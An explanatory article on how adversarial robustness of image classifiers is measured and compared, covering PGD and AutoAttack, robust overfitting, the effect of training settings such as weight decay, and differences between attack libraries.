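# Benchmarks for Comparing the Robustness of Deep Learning Components

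## What goes into a robustness score?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Engineers build a deep learning system from replaceable components, such as an architecture, an activation function, an optimizer and a training method. Researchers compare these components to learn which make a system harder to fool, and they usually report the result as a single percentage.

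A typical result is "48.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10". *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports this result for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 images for testing. The model classified 82.52% of the unaltered test images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is the 48.51% it classified correctly after an attack program had slightly altered each image. This is a middling score, since the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, range from 27% to 64% under the same attack and the same limit on the changes.

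The other 51.49% of the images fall into two groups. The model had 17.48% wrong from the start, and the attack turned a further 34.01% from right to wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call these shares the natural error and the boundary error, and write

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

for the robust error as a whole. The name "boundary error" refers to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the model's answer changes. An image adds to the boundary error if the model classifies it correctly but a small push can carry it across.

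### Which changes the attacker may make

An adversarial example is an altered input that the model gets wrong although the alteration is too small to change the right answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. A classifier g computes a score gₖ(x) for each class k and answers with the highest. Take an image x that g correctly assigns to class c. A second image z is an adversarial example for x if

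argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c, d(x, z) ≤ ε, and z ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

In words, the highest score at z belongs to a wrong class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is still a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The threat model consists of the distance measure, the budget and an assumption about what the attacker knows. In the common white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

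Most work measures the perturbation δ = z − x with one of two distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so δ is a list of 3,072 numbers.

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The score of 48.51% is for the ℓ∞ distance with ε = 8/255. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. For ℓ2, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the same budget for its public leaderboard. With this ℓ2 budget, the attacker can shift one value by half its range if all the others stay the same. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about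 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a score under one distance cannot be converted into a score under the other.

The attacker's budget, ε, has to be small for a robustness score to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which would defeat any classifier. Small differences in ε also matter. Some papers round 8/255 (0.0314) down to 0.031, and Pang and colleagues list results for the two budgets separately.

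### How PGD finds an adversarial example

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most common attack. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about the true class y. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. One step of the ℓ∞ version is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

The attack runs as follows:

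1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the image forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient ∇ₓL. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry and move each value by a fixed step size α in that direction.
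4. Apply the projection Π: pull every value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and likewise any value outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and perhaps start again from other random points.

The "PGD-10" of Pang and colleagues takes ten steps of 2/255 from each of five random starts. The ten steps total 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed interval of 16/255. An attack with a single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The number of steps can change the score substantially. One CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

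PGD is a fixed-budget attack: it takes ε as given and looks for the highest loss inside that limit. A minimum-norm attack solves the reverse problem,

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the model misclassifies x + δ,

and so returns a distance for each image where a fixed-budget attack returns a success or a failure. Distances hold more information, because anyone can recover the robust accuracy at a given ε by counting the images whose distance exceeds it. A fixed-budget attack can also produce distances, at a price. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, reruns such attacks at different values of ε to find the smallest one at which each attack succeeds.

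### The four attacks inside AutoAttack

Whoever runs PGD must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the standard loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p_y for a model that gives the true class the probability p_y. Networks compute their probabilities from raw class scores called logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on. The gradient of cross-entropy is

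(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i).

When the model is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0. Each term of the gradient is then nearly zero, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this confidence without changing any of the model's answers. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but gradient-based attacks miss them. Croce and Hein tested another group's CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack using cross-entropy but only 40.22% under their full test.

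That full test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model:

- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size, run for 100 steps. The step size starts at 2ε. At preset checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same step rule with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its targeted form, which aims at one particular wrong class t, the loss is −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2), where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Rescaling the logits changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so it has no effect. The attack makes nine runs with nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class.
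- FAB is a minimum-norm attack, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after all four attacks. For such an image, the two APGD attacks alone take about 1,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 50 for Pang and colleagues' PGD-10.

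Combining attacks helps when a component interferes with one kind of attack. For example, k-WTA is an activation function that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at the clean 79.28%. APGD-CE reduced it to 39.99%, APGD-DLR to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still cites k-WTA as a warning to designers of new modules.

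Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random parts. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They still present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, and allow for stronger tests.

### Why every score is an upper bound

Strictly speaking, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model is right for every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check them all, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard (in practice, hopeless at scale) even for networks with a single layer. An attack tries some perturbations and stops. If it finds an adversarial example, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the matter is still open, yet the image goes into the score as robust. Hence

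true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any attack.

Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 shows how loose the bound can be. The figures below all use ε = 8/255, and only the attack changes from row to row.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.52 |
| SPSA, 10,000 steps (estimates gradients from the model's outputs) | 61.69 |
| PGD, 10 steps, cross-entropy | 53.58 |
| RayS (uses only the predicted class) | 53.34 |
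| PGD, 1,000 steps, cross-entropy | 52.31 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, C&W loss | 50.55 |
| AutoAttack | 48.51 |

Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 1,000, and from five random starts to ten, lowered the measured robust accuracy by only 1.3 points. Switching to the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, lowered it by another 1.8. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack was thorough. When several attacks are run on the same model, the lowest accuracy is the best estimate of its robustness, and the true value may be lower still.

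Proofs can bound robust accuracy from below. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a verification program proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, and as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below it. The two are occasionally close. For one model of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, ε = 0.3), Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack and the proven minimum was 93.32%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. Usually the gap is much wider, and benchmarks mostly rely on attacks.

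### Training against the attack

Most robust models owe their robustness to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ within the budget.

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights θ that keep the average loss low under such perturbations. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start.

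The procedure is approximate, since PGD may not reach the inner maximum and the theorem that justifies the weight update assumes a smoother function than real networks compute. Still, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in the experiments. Network size also mattered, as the smallest networks learned nothing when trained against PGD and gave the same class for every image.

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES training method from their split of the robust error. It minimises L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)), the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty for how far the model's output probabilities shift under the worst perturbation. The weight β sets the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses the recommended value of 6 for CIFAR-10.

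Researchers also vary parts other than the training method. The right-hand column lists the choices Pang and colleagues made for the 48.51% model.

| Part | What it is | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the network: its layers, their width and their connections | ResNet-18 |
| Activation function | The nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input | ReLU, max(0, x) |
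| Optimizer | The rule that turns gradients into weight updates | SGD with momentum |
| Weight decay | A pull on every weight towards zero at each update | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch normalization mode | Whether the layers that rescale activations use the current batch's statistics (train mode) or stored averages (eval mode) while PGD generates the training images | Train |
| Label smoothing | A training target that gives the true class a little less than 100% and shares the rest among the other classes | None |

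### Four inputs, one number

A robustness score therefore depends on four inputs: the model, its training recipe, the attack and its code, and the measure. The model includes the architecture and activation function. The recipe includes the other rows of the table, as well as choices such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the rule for choosing the final model. A comparison isolates the effect of one input only when the other three are the same.

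Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is so common that the choice of measure is easy to overlook. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which Zhang and colleagues won with TRADES, instead ranked entries by the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations that fooled them.

Changing the attack can reverse a ranking. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. The fast method LIET beat PGD training with weight averaging (where the final model is a running average of the weights) by 56.69% to 55.05% under PGD-10, but lost by 49.99% to 50.49% under AutoAttack. Attacks with nearly the same name can also differ. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, far above the best scores in *VanillaBench*. But its model starts each computation from a random internal state, so the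 paper used AutoAttack-rand, a variant for such models, and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws. The paper cautions that scores from the standard version are not a matched comparison.

The training recipe distorts comparisons just as much. Like Pang and colleagues, Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255, but their baseline scored 44.28%, more than four points below the 48.51% of Pang and colleagues. Pan and Yao got 44.33% for the same combination, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 over three seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a training run), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The learning rate schedules, the number of epochs and the code all differed. Gonçalves and colleagues then added their own module, A3, which rescales activations inside the network, and reached 47.28%. That is a gain of 3.00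 points over their own baseline, which used the same recipe and attack, but it would look like a loss next to the 48.51% of Pang and colleagues, whose network had no extra module.

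## How much of a reported gain comes from the training settings?

The four-point gap between those two ResNet-18 baselines is larger than the gains reported for many new defenses. Pang and colleagues set out to find which settings cause such gaps. They started from the finding in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) that plain PGD training matches almost every later method, including TRADES, if it is stopped at the right time.

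### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image classifier's test error tends to keep falling even after the network has fitted every training image, so the usual practice is to train for as long as possible. In adversarial training, long runs can reduce robustness. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, which lasts 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run. The loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling, so the network was getting better at images it had already seen while getting worse at new ones. Rice and colleagues named this effect robust overfitting.

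They found it on four image datasets. The table below shows accuracies, converted from the error rates they report. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Best (%) | Final (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
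| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The remedy is early stopping, in which the training program saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) and the researcher keeps the best one. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES under a 20-step PGD attack, which researchers generally considered a large improvement over PGD training. Early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% under the same attack. When Rice and colleagues used their own, slightly stronger implementation of the PGD attack, PGD training reached 56.8% and TRADES reached 55.0%. TRADES itself depended on early stopping. Its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran its training to the end.

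Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test images is a form of cheating, because the test set then influences the model. Rice and colleagues measured the effect by holding back 1,000 training images and choosing the checkpoint on those. The chosen model, a variant of ResNet-18, scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. The difference was small in this case, but they still urge researchers to use separate validation images.

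No other remedy did better on its own. Penalties on large weights, cutout (blanking out a patch of each training image) and mixup (blending pairs of images) left the final model between 44.8% and 51.2%, even with the best setting for each. Models trained with smoother learning rate schedules also overfitted, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from the abrupt schedule. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement.

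### Twenty-one methods, nineteen recipes

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping could not be the whole explanation. The published code for TRADES already stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped, so TRADES had the same advantage. The PGD models of Rice and colleagues were also much more robust than those of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping.

The code showed three further differences. TRADES used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, started the training attack from a normally distributed random point, and kept batch normalization in eval mode during the attack. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a uniformly distributed starting point, and batch normalization in train mode. Each is a confounder, another difference between two experiments that could explain the gap in their results.

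Pang and colleagues then went through tens of papers and took the settings from the text or, by hand, from the code. Their published list covers 21 methods on CIFAR-10. Nine use a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight use 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four use 1 × 10⁻⁴. Batch sizes run from 32 to 256 images, initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, and the length of training from 30 epochs to 300. Only TRADES and Rice and colleagues stop training early. A few rows give an idea of the spread:

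| Method | Initial learning rate | Epochs (learning rate drops at) | Batch size | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 0.1 | 200 (100, 150) | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PGD training, Rice and colleagues | 0.1 | 200 (100, 150) | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TRADES | 0.1 | 76 (75) | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.1 | 300 (150, 250) | 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MMA training | 0.3 | 128 (51, 77, 102) | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
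| Friendly adversarial training | 0.1 | 120 (60, 90, 110) | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only three of the 21 methods in the survey share all the training settings it lists. One is the original PGD training, and another has a code repository with the same name as that of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers seem to reuse settings along with code. Pang and colleagues suspect that this is how a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ became so common in adversarial training, since 5 × 10⁻⁴ is a standard value elsewhere in deep learning.

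### Weight decay alone

Pang and colleagues measured the effect of each setting by changing one at a time from a default recipe. The default is PGD training for 110 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, which falls tenfold at epoch 100 and again at 105. For every run, they report the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy.

Weight decay had the largest effect. The table shows two Wide ResNets, which are ResNets with many more channels in each layer. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the usual width, and WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as that. The results for each network differ only in the weight decay used.

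| Network | Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from the smallest value to the largest adds 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy changes by 0.20. A researcher who tuned the training settings on clean accuracy would see no reason to prefer one value over another. Doubling the network's width at the best weight decay adds only 1.07 points under AutoAttack.

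Networks with a small weight decay learn faster and start to overfit sooner, so they may have been less robust only because the learning rate dropped too late, at epoch 100. Pang and colleagues tested this by moving the drops to epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller values, just before overfitting set in. These networks matched the clean accuracy of the 5 × 10⁻⁴ network but were still less robust. Plots of the decision boundary suggest instead that the larger weight decay helped by leaving more room between the images and the boundary.

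Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, as one of their remedies for overfitting, but they missed this effect. The smallest value they tried was 5 × 10⁻⁴, and most published methods used one of two smaller values.

The other settings matter less, except for batch size when the learning rate is not adjusted to match. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, WRN-34-10 scored 56.60% under PGD-10 with 128 images per batch and 50.17% with 512. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size brought the score for 512 back up to 55.49%. Changing the batch size to suit the hardware without adjusting the learning rate can therefore lower the score by six points.

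Batch normalization mode mostly affects clean accuracy. Across six architectures, generating the training images in eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.34 to +0.24 points. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode anyway, because in train mode the layers also record statistics from every intermediate PGD step, which makes the averages used by the finished model less accurate. Mild label smoothing added 0.5 to 1 point, and warming up the learning rate or the perturbation budget over the first epochs had almost no effect.

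The gains from individual settings also don't add up when the settings are combined. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with label smoothing, eval mode and a smooth activation function together, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.21%, almost the same as the 52.19% from the default recipe.

### TRADES with one number changed

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ in place of its original 2 × 10⁻⁴. They summarise the result as a gain of about 4% under AutoAttack and about 1% in clean accuracy. Their detailed results are more modest:

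| Network | ε | Batch normalization mode | AutoAttack, 2 × 10⁻⁴ (%) | AutoAttack, 5 × 10⁻⁴ (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | Train | 51.52 | 53.51 | 1.99 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | Eval | 51.85 | 54.64 | 2.79 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | Train | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | Eval | 51.54 | 53.80 | 2.26 |
| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | Train | 51.18 | 54.22 | 3.04 |
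| WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | Eval | 50.59 | 54.39 | 3.80 |

The average gain is 2.8 points, and only the last row comes near four. Clean accuracy fell slightly in one of the six pairs. Still, changing one overlooked training setting improves results by two to four points, about as much as the gains that papers report for new methods.

The effect also depends on the training method. The next table shows the same change for four methods on WRN-34-10, all in train mode. FreeAT reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by reusing gradients, and FastAT does so by using a single-step attack.

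| Method | AutoAttack, 2 × 10⁻⁴ (%) | AutoAttack, 5 × 10⁻⁴ (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| FreeAT | 44.24 | 45.66 | 1.42 |
| FastAT | 42.99 | 44.06 | 1.07 |

These figures largely resolve the puzzle that Pang and colleagues started with. When each method keeps the weight decay and batch normalization mode its own group chose, Rice and colleagues' PGD training scores 52.19% and Zhang and colleagues' TRADES scores 51.54%, so the newer method seems to offer no gain. When both use the same settings, TRADES leads by 2.22 points at the smaller weight decay and by 1.64 at the larger one, though at the larger one its clean accuracy is about two points lower than PGD training's. TRADES helps under AutoAttack by much less than the original comparison suggested, but by more than Rice and colleagues concluded from PGD.

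### Released checkpoints

Many groups publish the trained weights of their best model, and the 2020 AutoAttack leaderboard ranked models using those weights. This lets anyone check a score, but the ranking compares whole training recipes, and readers mistake it for a ranking of methods.

At ε = 0.031, the released TRADES checkpoint scored 53.08%, just below the 53.34% of self-adaptive training on the same WRN-34-10 architecture. According to the survey, self-adaptive training used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 epochs, while TRADES used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 76 epochs. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the larger weight decay from five seeds and got 54.28% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, which is nearly a point above self-adaptive training. This comparison isn't fair either, because TRADES now has tuned settings and self-adaptive training still has its original ones. Pang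 and colleagues therefore ask others to retrain earlier defenses as well.

The estimated gain from weight decay also depends on the baseline. Pang and colleagues got 51.85% when they trained TRADES with its original weight decay and eval mode. That is 1.23 points below the weights Zhang and colleagues released, possibly because Pang and colleagues used a longer schedule. The five-seed average is therefore 2.43 points above their own baseline but only 1.20 above the released weights. The 2.43-point gain isolates weight decay, since everything else in the pipeline stayed the same, while the 1.20-point gain also includes the effect of any other differences between the two groups' training runs.

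### Stopping the attack early

"Early stopping" can also refer to a different method, friendly adversarial training, which shortens the PGD attack that generates the training images. The attack stops a few steps (the "tolerance") after an image crosses the decision boundary. The network trains on milder adversarial examples, and its clean accuracy improves. Pang and colleagues tested three versions, which differ in the epochs at which the tolerance grows.

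| Network and version | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full attack | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| ResNet-18, tolerance grows at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| ResNet-18, at 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| ResNet-18, at 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |
| WRN-34-10, full attack | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-10, at 60 and 100 | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |

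Evaluating with a weak attack such as PGD-10 hides much of the robustness lost by training with a weak attack. The last version gains 2.74 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.19 points of robustness under PGD-10, but it loses 2.38 points under AutoAttack. The pattern is the same on ResNet-18, with losses of under one point under PGD-10 and 1.91 to 2.55 points under AutoAttack.

Training with TRADES can make a network look much more robust than it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different seeds. One network scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, which is a normal gap. Another scored 28.72% under PGD-10 and 10.42% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%, a clear sign of gradient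 masking. PGD-10 therefore ranked the second network higher, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half that of the first.

Li and colleagues counted how often this happens by training ten networks for each combination of settings. They called a network unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, set to 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten networks were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at a batch size of 128. With the usual β of 6, at most one network in ten was unstable. Small changes in training settings can therefore make PGD scores unreliable, and repeated runs are needed to see how often this happens.

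### What has held up since

Robust overfitting remains a problem. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the best and the last checkpoint for every model. Between the two, robust accuracy fell from 44.11% to 37.23% for a WRN-34-10 trained with SGD, the standard optimizer, and from 22.22% to 8.40% for an SGD-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The paper still recommends early stopping, and acknowledges that choosing the checkpoint on a small validation subset may bias its results. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also calls robust overfitting a central failure mode, and treats early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is severe at larger perturbation budgets such as 8/255 and much weaker at 2/255.

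The stopping rule can change which component wins. In the WRN-34-10 experiments of Yan and colleagues, SGD beat the optimizer AdamW on the best checkpoints, 44.11% to 42.47%, but AdamW beat SGD on the last ones, 41.38% to 37.23%. A paper that reports only one checkpoint would miss this reversal. SAM, an optimizer that nudges the weights at each step in search of flatter regions of the loss, barely overfitted on this network. It scored 46.08% on its best checkpoint and 46.20% on its last, but it requires a second backward pass for every update.

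Many recipes now use a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, including those of Yan and colleagues and Gonçalves and colleagues, but sharing this value has not made scores comparable. On WRN-34-10, as on ResNet-18, Gonçalves and colleagues started from a plain PGD baseline about four points below that of Pang and colleagues (48.18% against 52.19% under AutoAttack), despite using the same weight decay and batch size. Adding their A3 module raised the score to 51.62%, which made up most of the difference. Their TRADES baseline, at 49.33%, was also more than four points below that of Pang and colleagues.

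Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, so training continued for 25 epochs after the first drop, compared with ten for Pang and colleagues. If the tested weights come from the end of the run, robust overfitting could account for part of the gap. Gonçalves and colleagues took their training settings from earlier papers on similar modules to keep the comparison with those modules fair. It is unknown whether A3 would add as much to a stronger baseline.

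A weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is also not the best choice against every attacker. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) examines hyperparameter tuning against two attackers who cannot see the model's weights. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, and a query attacker uses the model's answers to repeated queries. In a sweep of weight decay for a single centrally trained model, accuracy under transfer attacks peaked at 41% with a weight decay of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and was zero at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Accuracy under query attacks was similar at those two settings, 26% and 28%. Pang and colleagues had warned that their conclusions from CIFAR-10 might not carry over to other datasets or training methods, and a change of threat model evidently matters too.

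The practice they criticised is still common. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses their 110-epoch schedule for its main experiments but switches to 200 epochs when it compares itself with the leading methods, because those methods use 200. This at least keeps the schedule equal within each comparison. *Generalist++* (2025) trains every baseline from scratch with that method's own public code. This avoids re-implementation errors, but it also means that each method is trained with its code's default weight decay, schedule and stopping rule unless someone overrides them.

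## Does the same attack give the same result in every library?

An attack is also a program with default settings, and most researchers use one that somebody else wrote, usually from a public library such as Foolbox, CleverHans, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust, Adversarial Library (AdvLib) or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Each library has its own version of PGD, so two papers that report accuracy "under PGD" may have run different code.

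*AttackBench* compares these versions under equal conditions. Papers on new attacks usually show the new attack beating older ones, but the target models and measures of success differ from paper to paper. Many groups rewrite older attacks without checking them against the original code, and some of the rewritten versions are faulty, as in DEEPSEC, an earlier platform for comparing attacks and defenses. The amount of computation differs too, even when every attack gets the same number of steps, because an attack with random restarts repeats its whole run several times and some attacks use further passes to tune their own settings.

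### Counting every pass

The benchmark has five stages:

1. Assemble a "model zoo", a set of target models with and without defenses.
2. Run every attack on every model within a fixed query budget, and record the smallest successful perturbation for each image.
3. Compare each attack's results on one model with the best results that any attack achieved on that model. This gives the attack's local optimality.
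4. Average the local scores over all the models to get the global optimality.
5. Rank the attacks by global optimality, separately for each distance measure.

The zoo has five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. One CIFAR-10 model is an undefended WRN-28-10. The other four use, respectively, a certified defense, adversarial training meant to carry over to unseen attacks, the k-WTA activation function, and adversarial training with data augmentation. The ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. An attack that works well on only one kind of model gets a low average.

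In the second stage, a wrapper around the model counts every forward and backward pass the attack makes. The limit is 2,000 passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps of PGD at two passes each. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class for every image and a gradient of zero. The attack keeps running without an error but can make no further progress. This enforces the limit without edits to the attack's code, which could introduce new mistakes.

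The wrapper also stores the best adversarial image that passes through it, meaning the one closest to the original, so the result doesn't depend on which image the attack returns. Many attack programs return the image from their last step, which may be worse than an earlier one.

To get distances from fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the benchmark runs them at a starting value of ε (1/255 for the ℓ∞ distance), then doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, it repeatedly tries the midpoint. It splits the 2,000 passes across ten runs, so each value of ε gets about 200.

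Attacks generally keep their library's default settings. The main exception is the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, whose usual 10,000 steps would exceed the limit.

### Robustness curves and optimality

The third stage starts from a robustness curve. For an attack a, the curve ρₐ(ε) gives the model's robust accuracy at each perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0 it equals the clean accuracy ρ, and it falls as ε grows. The usual score at 8/255 is a single point on this curve. A stronger attack pushes the whole curve down, so the area under it is a measure of the attack's strength:

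AURECₐ(ε₀) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε₀.

This area is the average distance over all test images, where an image the model gets wrong from the start counts as 0 and any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀.

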